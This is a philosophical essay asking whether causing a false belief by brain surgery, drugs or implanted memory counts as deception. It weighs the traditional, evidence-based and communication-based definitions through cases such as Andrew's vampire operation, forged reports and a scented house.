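# Deception and manipulation: whether changing someone's beliefs by brainwashing or altering their memory counts as deceiving them

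## The question and the terms it turns on

On nearly every account, to deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief. People mostly do this by lying, but they also do it by faking, hinting and keeping quiet, and the philosophical literature on deception has developed around such methods. More unusual methods, such as months of indoctrination or, in thought experiments, surgery, can also cause false beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether these methods count as deception.

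In the standard case, Andrew operates on Ben's brain to make him believe that there are vampires in England, which Andrew knows is false. Ben wakes up believing it. Has Andrew deceived Ben? The question would be the same if Andrew had used an electric shock or a drug instead of surgery. The case appears in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites a 1976 paper by Gary Fuller.

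The operation looks much like deception. Andrew deliberately gave Ben a belief that Andrew knew was false, and a successful lie would have had the same result. The operation also fits the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Yet "you deceived me" sounds like the wrong complaint for Ben to make, however badly we think of Andrew. Andrew told and showed Ben nothing, so Ben had nothing to misjudge. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues for roughly this reason that the operation is not deception in the conventional sense. He holds that deception has to engage the victim's power of judgement, which tampering with the brain does not do.

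The surgeon is a fictional figure whom Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, calls "the advanced neurosurgeon of the philosophical imagination". The example is useful because the surgeon has the same aim as an ordinary liar and the victim ends up with the same false belief, but the surgeon does not produce that belief in the usual way. Anyone who still calls this deception must think that how the belief is produced does not matter.

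### Belief and evidence

To believe something, as the word is used here, is to take it to be true. Ben can have his belief about vampires without thinking about them. It is enough that he would answer "yes" if asked, and perhaps that he would pack garlic for a trip to London. Having a false belief differs from being ignorant. Someone who thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga has a false belief (it is Tallinn), while someone who has no idea what the capital is lacks a belief about it. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also counted some ways of producing ignorance as deception. They called it negative deception when one person makes another lose a true belief or keeps the other from gaining one.

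Belief also comes in degrees. Philosophers often measure a person's confidence in a claim on a scale from 0, certainty that it is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Suppose Ben's confidence that there are vampires in England was 0.001 before the operation, and Andrew raised it only to 0.4. Ben would still not believe in the vampires, but he would be much further from the truth than before. Most definitions of deception concern outright belief, so they would not count this operation as deception, whatever they imply about the successful one. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, uses a broader notion, on which misleading people means moving them further from the truth. In the standard case Ben believes outright, so this complication does not arise.

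Evidence is what gives a person reason to believe something, such as footprints, a photograph, a witness's word, or a look through the window. It can be misleading. Footprints that a burglar has planted are still evidence for the detective who finds them, and a careful detective may draw a false conclusion from them.

The debate depends mainly on the distinction between what causes a belief and what the believer bases it on. Every belief has causes, but the believer bases it on only some of them. If Ben had read about the vampires in a newspaper he trusted, the report would have been both the cause of his belief and his evidence for it. The scalpel is only a cause, because Ben does not reason from it and may not even know it was used. If he found out, he would have a reason to give up the belief.

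### Lying and deceiving

Andrew did not lie to Ben, because he made no statement. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Andrew may still have deceived Ben, because people often deceive without meeting those conditions.

People can deceive others without making a statement. Kant's example is someone who packs a bag as though leaving on a holiday, in order to catch a thief. People can also deceive by telling the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary had a date with him the night before. People can even deceive someone they aren't addressing, as when two people who know that the F.B.I. is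 tapping their telephone discuss a pick-up that will never happen.

A person can also lie without deceiving. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure", so you have not deceived someone until they have the false belief. Because "lie" is not a success verb, if Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his Fascist interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks his comrade is somewhere else, but the man happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was, because what he got them to believe was true. Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, go further and hold that a liar need not even intend to deceive.

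So a theory of lying will not settle the case of Andrew and Ben. Whether an act is deception depends largely on its result, and people can deceive by a very wide range of methods. The dispute is over whether surgery is one of them.

### Whether a deceiver must intend to deceive

Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has unknowingly caused Paul to believe something false. Leonard Linsky, Annette Barnes, Carson, Saul and many others hold that she has not deceived him, because deceiving is intentional. They use the word "mislead" for what Steffi did, since it covers causing false beliefs either intentionally or inadvertently.

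The argument for requiring intention is that a theory of deception needs a principled way to exclude mistakes and accidents, and misleading someone intentionally is neither. Krstić explains the difference between mistakes and accidents with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. If I take careful aim at what I think is my donkey and kill yours, I have shot yours by mistake. If I aim at my own donkey but it moves as I fire and the bullet hits yours, I have shot yours by accident. Similarly, a person who sincerely tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads you by mistake, while a person who means to text you a smiling face but trips and sends a sad one misleads you by accident.

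Chisholm and Feehan, Fuller, and Alfred Mele reject the requirement that deception be intentional. Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing that they were. He thought he had deceived his son unintentionally. Krstić replies that Mele misled his son by mistake. People do say "you deceived me" in such cases, but they also say that their eyes deceived them, and Krstić thinks such loose uses cannot establish what deception is.

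Krstić nevertheless rejects the intention requirement too, partly because of animals. As Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, requiring an intention to cause false beliefs rules out much of the deception in the animal kingdom, where creatures such as fireflies and butterflies have evolved to mislead. The western hog-nosed snake plays dead in front of predators, and it is implausible that the snake has a plan. Krstić proposes that a behaviour or trait is deceptive when its function is to mislead, and that deception occurs when it contributes to misleading partly because it has that function. Natural selection can give a behaviour such a function, and so can a person's intention, which is why ordinary lies still qualify. On this account, the snake's performance counts as deception, but Mele's remark about the keys does not, because he made it in order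 to inform.

Andrew meant to give Ben a false belief, so his act meets any requirement that deception be intentional. Misleading Ben was also the purpose of the operation, so Krstić's definition, read literally, covers it too. The remaining dispute is about how Ben came to have the belief, which is a separate issue from intention. Fuller, for example, thought that people could deceive inadvertently, but only through evidence.

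### Deception, manipulation and wrongdoing

If Andrew did not deceive Ben, we might say instead that he manipulated him. Roughly, manipulation is influence on someone's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Cohen traces a similar definition to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's work on informed consent, and considers it crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to give her. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. Philosophers disagree about whether every form of influence between argument and force counts as manipulation.

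An influence bypasses reasoning when it changes a person's mental state without the person's own perception and judgement playing any part. Andrew's operation on Ben does this, but Irving's guilt trip does not, because Tonya notices that she feels bad, thinks it over (perhaps not very well) and gives in. The operation is more like what writers on free will call manipulation and the encyclopedia calls global manipulation, which is the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind by neurological engineering or brainwashing. But Andrew changes only one belief, so his case combines the method of global manipulation with an effect no larger than that of a lie.

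It helps to ask separately whether the operation is deception, whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong, because most combinations of answers are possible. Suppose Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He thinks it is ugly and too tight, but says yes. If she believes him, he has deceived her, and many people would see nothing wrong in it. A guilt trip that relies entirely on true facts may be manipulative, and rather nasty, without producing any false belief. How far deception and manipulation overlap is contested. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who disagree about what the words mean are at serious risk of arguing past each other when they discuss the ethics.

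That risk is high in Andrew's case, because "deceive" is usually a word of blame. Someone appalled by the operation may want to call it deception just to condemn it, and may mistake "he did not deceive Ben" for a defence of Andrew. Operating on a man's brain to change what he thinks is a grave wrong whether or not it counts as deception. The classification might still matter morally. Cohen holds that deception is normally worse than manipulation, while Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, denies that the distinction supports any such ranking. But that argument can only start once it is clear what each of them means by deception.

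### The possible answers

One answer is that Andrew did deceive Ben. This follows from the traditional definition of deception, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The definition doesn't limit the means used. Carson's 2010 version doesn't either, and it requires only that the deceiver not believe the thing to be true. Cohen names Carson's version as a good example of a definition that allows for deception by brain stimulation. The answer depends on the wording of these definitions, which a philosopher could have chosen with only lies and tricks in mind.

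Others answer no, because Andrew gave Ben no evidence. On this evidence view, deceivers must bring about evidence on which the victim bases the false belief. Fuller, Linsky and Barnes held some form of it. Mahon (2007) also does in *A Definition of Deceiving*, and adds that deceiving must involve the agency of the deceived person. Fallis has recently defended a definition in terms of evidence. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, includes a similar condition in an account of deceptive communication, requiring that the deceiver provide what she believes to be fake or insufficient evidence. Harris makes a related point about the word "mislead", and doubts that the imaginary neurosurgeon misleads the patient.

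Cohen also answers no, but because Andrew communicated nothing. On his convincing view, the deceiver must communicate a falsehood, in words or by a gesture that people would understand as a message, and the victim must come to believe it as a direct result. This condition is stricter than the evidence view's. Fallis objects that it excludes clear cases of deception, so he and Cohen agree about brain surgery but differ on other cases.

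The remaining possibility is that the answer depends on what Andrew altered. In the standard case he installs only the belief. Suppose instead that he implants an apparent memory, which is an experience of seeming to remember something. Ben wakes up seeming to remember a pale figure with fangs in a Yorkshire churchyard, and concludes that there are vampires in England. This time Ben infers the belief himself from what he seems to remember. Anyone who holds that Andrew didn't deceive Ben in the standard case, because Ben had no evidence, now has to say whether an implanted memory is evidence.

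## The view that any intended false belief is deception

The dictionary definition of deception is very broad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a white object that looks red in a certain light causes people to believe something false, so under this definition the object deceives them. The traditional definition is narrower because it requires someone to cause the false belief intentionally. This excludes both the white object and the case of Steffi's talk on Lewis.

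Requiring intention does not rule out honest people who are wrong. A doctor who recommends a useless treatment in good faith intentionally gets her patients to believe that it works. The traditional definition excludes her by also requiring that deceivers know or believe the thing to be false. This definition is still a common starting point. *Defining Strategic Deception* (Thormann, 2026) starts from it when asking how to define deception by AI systems. But philosophers have broadened the definition to cover cases it seems to miss.

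### Deceivers who have no opinion

Bas van Fraassen describes a man, Michael, who has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. The bridge is dangerous, and Michael seems to have deceived her about it. But on the traditional definition he has not deceived her, because he never believed that the bridge was unsafe.

In a stranger case from Barnes, a reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden. Alyce wants to guarantee that Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit, so she puts a fake one there too. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce cannot tell which rabbit Evelyn means. Barnes thinks Alyce has still deceived Evelyn, even though Alyce neither knows nor believes that Evelyn's belief is false.

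Carson's remedy is to require only that the deceiver not believe the thing to be true. Michael and Alyce now count as deceivers, and the sincere doctor still does not. Mahon doubts that the cases force this change, and someone could resist it for Michael. If he convinced Gertrude by assuring her that the bridge was safe, he probably also got her to believe that he knew something about it, which he knew to be false. The traditional definition already counts that as deception, though about Michael rather than the bridge. The same reply works less well for Alyce. Evelyn no doubt assumed that nobody had put a fake rabbit in her garden, but Alyce only made that assumption false and didn't cause it.

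Wehofsits loosens the condition slightly differently, to include deceivers who are merely not convinced that the belief they cause is true. Suppose Michael is 70% confident that the bridge is safe, and he tells Gertrude flatly that it is. He meets Wehofsits's condition because he is not convinced. Whether he meets Carson's depends on whether 70% confidence counts as belief.

### Deceivers who keep a false belief alive

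The most common objection to the traditional definition is that a deceiver need not create a new belief. Suppose Ben believes in vampires but is starting to have doubts, and Andrew shows him a forged photograph to dispel them. Andrew has stopped Ben from giving up a false belief he already had, and that looks like deception too.

Chisholm and Feehan's test for such cases is whether the victim would have lost the belief without the deceiver's act. The Stanford entry allows a weaker test, which requires only that the victim would have been more likely to lose the belief without the act. The weaker test is easier to apply because nobody can be certain what Ben would have concluded without the photograph. Carson covers these cases by adding persisting in a belief to the definition of deception.

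Chisholm and Feehan, who also counted negative deception, went further and included some omissions. On their account, you can deceive a child by not correcting the child's belief in Santa Claus, or a colleague by letting him read that your chief executive resigned for health reasons when you know the company forced her out for mismanaging funds. Carson is more selective about silence, and holds, as Cohen reports, that withholding information can be deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. So an auditor who keeps quiet about the mismanagement might deceive the shareholders, but a neighbour who happens to know about it would not.

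### What Carson's definition implies about the operation

Cohen quotes Carson's definition in a form that includes both amendments: one person deceives another if and only if the deceiver "intentionally causes" the other "to believe x (or persist in believing x)", where x is false and the deceiver does not believe x is true. The Stanford entry cites the same page of Carson's book for a stricter version, which requires the deceiver to know or believe that x is false. The difference matters for Michael and Alyce but not for Andrew, because he knows there are no vampires in England.

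Andrew's operation meets every condition, so by this definition he has deceived Ben. The operation causes Ben to believe that there are vampires in England, since Ben would not have believed it otherwise. Andrew does this intentionally, the belief is false, and Andrew does not think it is true. He would also have deceived Ben by operating to stop an old belief in vampires from fading, because the definition includes causing a false belief to persist.

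Reading "causes" as "gives a reason to believe" would avoid this conclusion, but it would add an unstated requirement of evidence to the definition, which would then no longer be a rival to the evidence view. As written, the definition excludes the operation only if something goes wrong. If Andrew's hand slipped and Ben woke up believing in werewolves, Andrew would have caused that false belief, but not intentionally.

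### Reasons to accept this result

A defender of the traditional definition can simply agree that Andrew deceived Ben. There is a good deal to be said for this.

The traditional definition is simple, and it builds on the part of deception that philosophers dispute least, which is that deceivers affect what their victims believe. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, call this uncontroversial. They list other matters that have made deception hard to define, among them what each party knows, the means of deceiving, the difference between acts and omissions, and the content of the deceiver's intentions. Anyone who restricts the means has to state each restriction exactly and defend it against counterexamples, and the traditional definition needs no such defence. But Fehige and Wessels also expect any adequate definition to be complicated, and Carson's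 treatment of silence suggests that they are right. Once promises and professional duties help to decide who has deceived whom, the account is no longer purely about causing beliefs. The definition's simplicity counts in its favour, but I don't expect it to persuade anyone who finds the result about surgery absurd.

The definition also applies to any victim that can have beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. If a man pretends to throw a ball and his dog runs after it, he has deceived the dog, and we can say so without first settling whether dogs weigh evidence or understand messages. (Carson's wording mentions only persons, so only the older version has this advantage, though Carson's could easily be widened.) The example counts against accounts that require the victim to have sophisticated mental abilities. It gives weaker support to the claim that surgery can deceive,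 because the dog saw the man's arm move, and a defender of the evidence view could say that this was sufficient evidence for a dog.

A more serious reason is that a false belief may itself harm the victim. Fehige and Wessels ask what is wrong with causing a false belief "regardless of specific ways of doing so". They assume that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires, and that a desire is fulfilled only if what she wants is actually the case, whatever she believes. Suppose Mary strongly wants to stay in touch with her real life, and someone connects her to a pleasure machine while she sleeps. She will enjoy herself and never find out, but her desire is frustrated, so in that respect she is worse off. Fehige and Wessels then argue that most people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs about most things. If so, having a false belief usually frustrates a desire,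 and the belief is part of that harm even if it leads to no further harm.

On this argument, if the harm of being deceived is ending up with a false belief, Ben suffers that harm whether Andrew lies to him or operates on him. Fehige and Wessels deliberately set aside how the belief is caused, though they note that some ways of causing false beliefs do further damage, for example by eroding trust. They do not claim that every way of causing a false belief is deception, and showing that lies and surgery share a harm does not establish that both are deception.

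The success verbs "cure" and "persuade" differ in whether the means matter. A doctor can cure a patient by any means that works, including surgery. But a surgeon who gives a patient an opinion by operating on him has not persuaded him, even if it is the opinion the surgeon intended. Defenders of the traditional definition have to hold that "deceive" is like "cure". Their opponents think it is more like "persuade", and pointing to the harm does not settle the disagreement.

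### The argument from compromised reasoning

Another advantage of the traditional definition is that people can apply it without sorting good reasoning from bad. Cohen's account requires that sorting, because he holds that misleading manipulation makes a person's judgement work badly, while deception leaves it working normally and supplies it with false information. For example, two people are selling overpriced houses. One forges a surveyor's report, and the buyer reasons sensibly from it to a false conclusion about the house's value. The other hurries a tired buyer through the rooms and flatters him until he overestimates the value himself. Both sellers intended the false belief, but on Cohen's distinction the forger deceives and the flatterer manipulates, so intentionally causing a false belief is not enough for deception.

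Krstić (2024), in *Manipulation, Deception, the Victim's Reasoning and Her Evidence*, rejects an argument against the traditional definition of deception. The strongest version of the argument, according to Krstić, is that an act is manipulative but not deceptive if it compromises the victim's reasoning, and deceptive but not manipulative if it exposes the victim to misleading evidence that justifies the false belief. Krstić thinks the argument matters because philosophers have repeatedly used it against a definition that otherwise fits our most basic intuitions about deception.

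The two claims conflict when one act both compromises someone's reasoning and gives him misleading evidence. Suppose the forger keeps the buyer up for two nights before producing the report. One claim implies that the act is not deceptive, because the buyer's reasoning is compromised, while the other implies that it is, because the report is misleading evidence that justifies his belief. At least one claim therefore needs a restriction. One could classify each act by whichever factor did more to produce the belief, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure that. Ordinary swindles raise the same difficulty, since a false promise of riches often works partly because greed has already impaired the victim's judgement.

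Cohen himself gives a reason to doubt that the line is sharp. He observes that emotions and circumstances shape what people accept as a good reason, so purely rational persuasion may hardly exist outside fields such as logic and mathematics. Krstić and Chantelle Saville had already criticized his distinction in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* (2019), arguing among other things that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it.

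Rejecting the argument from compromised reasoning removes one reason to deny that Andrew deceived Ben, but it does not show that he did, and other reasons remain. Andrew did not give Ben misleading evidence, and he did not make him reason badly about vampires, because Ben did no reasoning about them. A philosopher could accept all of Krstić's criticism and still hold that an act that bypasses reasoning is not deception.

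Krstić also criticizes the traditional definition. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), he argues that it leads to paradox when applied to people who deceive themselves, because they would have to believe something false while also believing, as the deceiver, that it is false, and they would have to hide their own plan from themselves. Partly for this reason, he defines deception by its function. Elsewhere he argues that deception can occur without the deceiver sending any signal, so he could not deny that the operation was deception merely because Andrew communicated nothing. But he also accepts that some manipulation is not deceptive. In *Bald-faced lying to institutions* (2024), he argues that people who tell undisguised lies to institutions intend to manipulate the institution without deceiving anyone. Together, these positions do not settle whether the operation counts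 as deception.

### What people would ordinarily say

Much of the case against the traditional definition rests on which uses of the word "deceive" sound natural. Cohen admits that calling every intentional creation of a false belief deception would not be illogical. He objects that a classification should agree with "common linguistic sensibilities", and that counting brain operations as deception conflicts with them.

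The dictionary's wording seems to support the other side, but only weakly. Anyone who relies on it to count the operation as deception should also accept that the white object deceives people, which defenders of the traditional definition do not accept. A short dictionary entry describes how people typically use a word, and its editors were probably not thinking about neurosurgery.

Ordinary speech is also less uniform than Cohen's remark suggests. "Unless I am deceived" usually just means "unless I am mistaken", and in that sense Ben is certainly deceived about vampires. But the active sentence "Andrew deceived Ben" sounds wrong, which is some evidence that the verb, like "persuade", applies only when someone causes a belief by certain means.

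A defender of the traditional definition can explain the oddness differently. If someone burns a house to the ground, it is odd to say that he damaged it, even though he did, because the word understates what he did. "Andrew deceived Ben" may be odd in the same way, true but far too mild a description of cutting open someone's head. People might say "he didn't deceive Ben, he operated on his brain", just as they might say "he didn't damage the house, he destroyed it", without meaning that the weaker description is false.

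If this explanation is right, the oddness should fade as the method becomes milder. Suppose Andrew used a painless pulse from across the room to give Ben a trivial false belief, such as one about the date of a concert. "Deceived" would no longer be too mild a word, but it would probably still sound wrong to many people, and to that extent the explanation fails. However, people have had no practice in describing such pulses, so their reactions may be weak evidence.

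Surveys of ordinary speakers would be better evidence than philosophers' own sense of how the word is used, but neither Cohen nor the Stanford entry cites any when discussing cases like Andrew's operation. The experiments in *Bald-faced lies, blushing, and noses that grow* (2024) address a related question. Participants considered liars who give themselves away, for instance by blushing, and most said that these speakers were lying but did not intend to deceive anyone. Ordinary speakers can evidently distinguish lying from deceiving, but the experiments did not test which methods they count as deceiving.

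The other study, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), introduced a measure called belief misalignment, which concerns the false beliefs produced by a conversation with a language model. It matched people's judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures did. We would expect this on the traditional definition, which makes the false belief central. But the result could also fit the evidence view and Cohen's view, because in a conversation the listener forms beliefs from what the speaker says. To distinguish the three views, a survey would have to hold the false belief fixed and vary how the victim came to have it.

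Usage is therefore some evidence against calling the operation deception, but not strong evidence. An intuition about a word carries more weight when a reason supports it. Krstić supports his view that nobody deceives by mistake by pointing out that a mistake is a failure, whereas a deceiver succeeds in doing something. That reason doesn't rule out that Andrew deceived Ben, because Andrew succeeded in what he set out to do. Those who deny that he deceived Ben need a different reason, and the usual one is that Ben had no evidence for what he came to believe.

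## The view that deception must work through evidence

After the operation, Ben believes that there are vampires in England, but nothing he has seen, heard or read supports the belief. If a friend asks him why he believes it, he has no answer, or he makes one up. If Andrew had lied to him, Ben could have said "Andrew told me". According to the evidence view, the operation was not deception because a deceiver gives the victim evidence, and the victim forms the false belief on the basis of that evidence.

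The view fits the many ways people deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions unmarried people who wear wedding rings, impostors in police uniforms, and someone who posts a smiling face about news he is unhappy about. Each produces a sign that other people interpret, without making a statement. The view also explains why it makes sense to warn people about deceivers. Ben could have asked a lying Andrew how he knew about the vampires, or checked a forged document for signs of tampering, but being careful would not have helped him on the operating table.

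The entry credits the requirement to Linsky (1963), Fuller (1976), Frederick Schmitt (1988), Barnes (1997) and Mahon himself (2007). In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Mahon divides the requirement into two parts. Evidence must cause the false belief, and the deceiver must have brought about that evidence in order to cause the belief. Schmitt and Barnes were writing about self-deception, where the requirement is natural because people don't deceive themselves by operating on their own brains. On Wehofsits's account, a desire or fear leads them to treat the evidence in a biased way. For example, a husband might find innocent explanations for what he would otherwise recognise as clear signs of an affair.

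Harris goes further in a footnote, saying that even the broader word "mislead" does not fit a neurosurgeon who causes a patient's false beliefs by physically manipulating the brain. He gives no argument for this, but adds that Mahon and Fallis had made similar points about deceiving. If he is right, we cannot compromise by saying that Andrew misled Ben without deceiving him. The operation would lack something that even honest mistakes like Steffi's have, since Steffi did at least tell Paul something.

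### Mahon's definition

Mahon revised Fuller's definition of deception. In his version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, to deceive is to intentionally cause another person to have or keep a false belief. The deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false, and must cause the person to have or keep it by bringing about evidence on which the person bases it.

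The word "intentionally" excludes Steffi, whom Fuller would have included. "Another person" excludes self-deception. It seems to exclude dogs and infants too, but Mahon probably did not intend that, since in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he uses the same words in a simpler definition and still allows that people can deceive both.

Because the victim must have or keep a false belief, leaving someone ignorant does not count as deceiving them. Suppose Andrew hides a section of the newspaper so that Ben won't learn about an earthquake abroad. Chisholm and Feehan would call this negative deception. Mahon replies that Andrew has only kept Ben ignorant.

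A deceiver who "truly believes" that something is false is right that it is false. This requirement excludes Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge, and Mahon is content to say that Michael merely misled Gertrude about it. The case of Alyce and her fake rabbit is more awkward for Mahon, who suggests that what Alyce lacks is the true belief that she has deceived Evelyn. This seems a fair reply, since Alyce knows that anyone who takes the fake for a rabbit is wrong and just can't tell from a phone call whether Evelyn has done so.

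The evidence clause requires both that the deceiver bring about evidence and that the victim base the false belief on it. Suppose Andrew operates on Ben to make him believe in vampires, then leaves a forged letter about them on the bedside table. Ben reads the letter, but he is already sure that vampires exist, so he does not base his belief on it. Now suppose that the effect of the surgery wears off after a month, and Ben goes on believing in vampires only because he remembers the letter. On Mahon's definition, Andrew starts to deceive Ben at that point, a month after he last did anything. This sounds strange, but Ben is not fooled by the letter until then.

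### The two vampire books

After the brain operation case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two more from Fuller. In the first, Andrew gets Ben to read a book that purports to show that there are vampires in England, and Ben comes to believe it. In the second, Andrew has written the book himself. According to Mahon, Andrew deceives Ben only in the second case. Ben bases his belief on evidence in both cases, but Andrew brings about the evidence only when he writes the book.

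This verdict is hard to accept, partly because people who get someone to read a book usually recommend it. If Andrew tells Ben "you should read this, it's all in there", his recommendation is evidence that he produced. By Mahon's definition, Andrew then deceives Ben, whoever wrote the book.

We have to remove the recommendation to test the verdict properly. Suppose Andrew finds the book in a second-hand shop, sees that it is nonsense, and leaves it on the train seat where Ben sits every morning. Ben reads it and is convinced. Suppose also that the author believed every word, and so did not deceive Ben. If Mahon is right, Andrew did not deceive Ben either, so nobody did, even though Andrew planned for him to have this false belief and chose the book because it was misleading.

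The verdict also fits badly with other cases of deception in the same entry. An impostor in a police uniform need not have made the uniform, and Alyce could have bought her fake rabbit. If putting a bought fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden is deception, it would be odd for putting a bought book on Ben's seat not to be.

Someone could defend Mahon by distinguishing between creating a misleading fact and drawing attention to one. The impostor created one by putting on the uniform, and Alyce created one by putting a fake rabbit in the garden. But the book, with all its bad arguments, existed before Andrew walked into the shop, and he only made Ben aware of it. This distinction is real, but it does not seem to be the one between deceiving and not deceiving. Suppose an archive contains a letter describing a vampire attack and a later note in which the writer admits that it was a hoax. Andrew created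 neither, but if he silently hands Ben the letter and leaves the note in its box, he has surely deceived him.

One can hold the evidence view without accepting Mahon's verdict. The view could require only that a deceiver cause the victim to have the evidence, either by creating it or by leading the victim to it. Andrew would then deceive Ben with either book, but still not by operating on him. A librarian who fetches the vampire book for Ben would not be deceiving him, because the librarian doesn't intend to make him believe it.

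A deceiver can also work through other people. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case from Glen Newey in which a swindler wants to sell shares in his company. The victim distrusts the swindler but trusts his collaborator. At the swindler's request, the collaborator tells the victim that a firm called Sproggit plc is about to launch a takeover bid for the company, and that the swindler wrongly thinks there is no such bid. The swindler then announces the bid himself. He wants the victim to think he is trying to lie but has accidentally told the truth, and so to believe in the bid. His announcement can have this effect only because of what the collaborator said first, but he still deceives the victim. Similarly, if Andrew had paid a ghostwriter to produce the vampire book, he would have brought the evidence about without writing it himself.

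### Judgement without evidence

Mahon also holds that deceiving must involve the victim's agency. Wehofsits connects this with evidence. According to Wehofsits, deceivers work indirectly, through evidence, while people who change beliefs by neural manipulation bypass the victim's agency altogether. The two requirements are different, because a belief can involve a person's agency without resting on evidence. The difference is easy to miss in Ben's case, since the brain operation involves neither his agency nor any evidence.

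Cohen describes a seller who has read about marketing techniques and makes his house smell of fresh pine so that buyers will value it above the market price. The buyers look round the house and make up their own minds, so their agency is involved. The smell does raise their valuation, but they probably don't treat it as a sign of what the house is worth. If asked for their reasons, they would mention the kitchen and the garden, which are just as they appear to be.

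In other cases the victim exercises even more agency. Suppose Andrew offers Ben £10,000 to believe in vampires. Ben can't believe something just by deciding to, so he follows Pascal's advice to people who wanted to believe in God, which was to act as if they already did. He hangs up garlic and stays in after dark, and after a year he believes. Ben chose every step himself, but neither the money nor hanging up garlic is evidence that vampires exist. Nobody has deceived him, although Andrew intentionally caused him to have a false belief.

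So a definition that required only that the victim's agency be engaged would exclude surgery but not the scented house. Cohen also concludes that engaging the victim's agency is necessary for deception but not sufficient, and he adds a requirement about communication. The evidence view can exclude the scented house without that requirement.

Fallis defines deception in terms of evidence to distinguish it from non-deceptive manipulation. He agrees with Cohen that some ways of intentionally causing false beliefs are manipulation but not deception, and thinks they are even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he rejects Cohen's definition, and argues that his own draws the line between the two in the right place.

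An online shop that invents five-star reviews for a kettle gives its customers false evidence about the kettle. A shop that photographs the kettle in a warm light, so that customers vaguely think better of it, gives them little or no such evidence. The view can be harder to apply when a shop puts the kettle at the top of the page, because the position is evidence for customers who take the order of the list as a ranking by quality, but not for those who just click on whatever comes first.

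### Changing the input, the weighing or the result

Some invented numbers help to show exactly where an operation differs from a forgery. Suppose Ben's confidence that there are vampires in England is 0.01, so that in his view the odds are 1 to 99. Andrew forges a confidential hospital report about a patient with bite marks and no blood. Ben thinks that such a report would be 300 times likelier to exist if there were vampires than if there were not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising one's confidence in the light of evidence, he should multiply his odds by 300:

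(1 ÷ 99) × 300 ≈ 3.03

Odds of about 3 to 1 mean a confidence of about 0.75, so the forged report takes Ben from near certainty that there are no vampires to thinking that there probably are.

A surgeon could set Ben's confidence to 0.75 without any report. Another method lies between forgery and surgery. Suppose a third party, Carla, gives Ben a drug that makes him wildly overrate whatever he reads. He then sees an old newspaper cutting about a strange bite, which should only double his odds, raising his confidence from 0.01 to about 0.02. Under the drug, he multiplies his odds by 300 instead, and his confidence again rises to 0.75.

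The forger changes the input to Ben's reasoning, the drug changes how he weighs that input, and the surgeon produces the belief directly. Cohen distinguishes between giving someone false information and impairing their judgement. The surgeon's method is a third possibility, because Ben makes no judgement at all.

Ben gives both the forged hospital report and the newspaper cutting far more weight than they deserve. Andrew would have forged the report whether or not there were vampires, so it is worth a factor of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. But Andrew takes advantage of what Ben doesn't know, while Carla's drug makes Ben misuse the information he has. A sensible person who knew only what Ben knew might also have given the report a factor of 300, but would never have given the cutting that much.

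Instead of using a drug, Carla could change how Ben weighs the cutting by telling him, falsely, that the reporter was a famously careful coroner who had examined the body. Ben would then have a reason to give the cutting more weight, and Carla would have deceived him with an ordinary lie. So changing how someone weighs evidence is sometimes deception and sometimes not. On the evidence view, the difference is that the lie about the coroner is evidence and the drug isn't.

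People can weaken evidence in the same way. Harris discusses propaganda that spreads so many inconsistent stories that its audience stops trusting anything. After the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, media outlets linked to the Kremlin put out several incompatible explanations, including an attack by Ukrainian jets on American instructions and a NATO attempt on Putin's private plane. A viewer who gives up in confusion may treat a report that deserves a factor of 300 as if it deserved a factor barely above 1. The outlets changed how he weighs evidence by giving him bad evidence. Mahon's definition requires that deception work through evidence, but it also requires a false belief, so the outlets have not deceived him about the crash if he ends up with no false belief about it.

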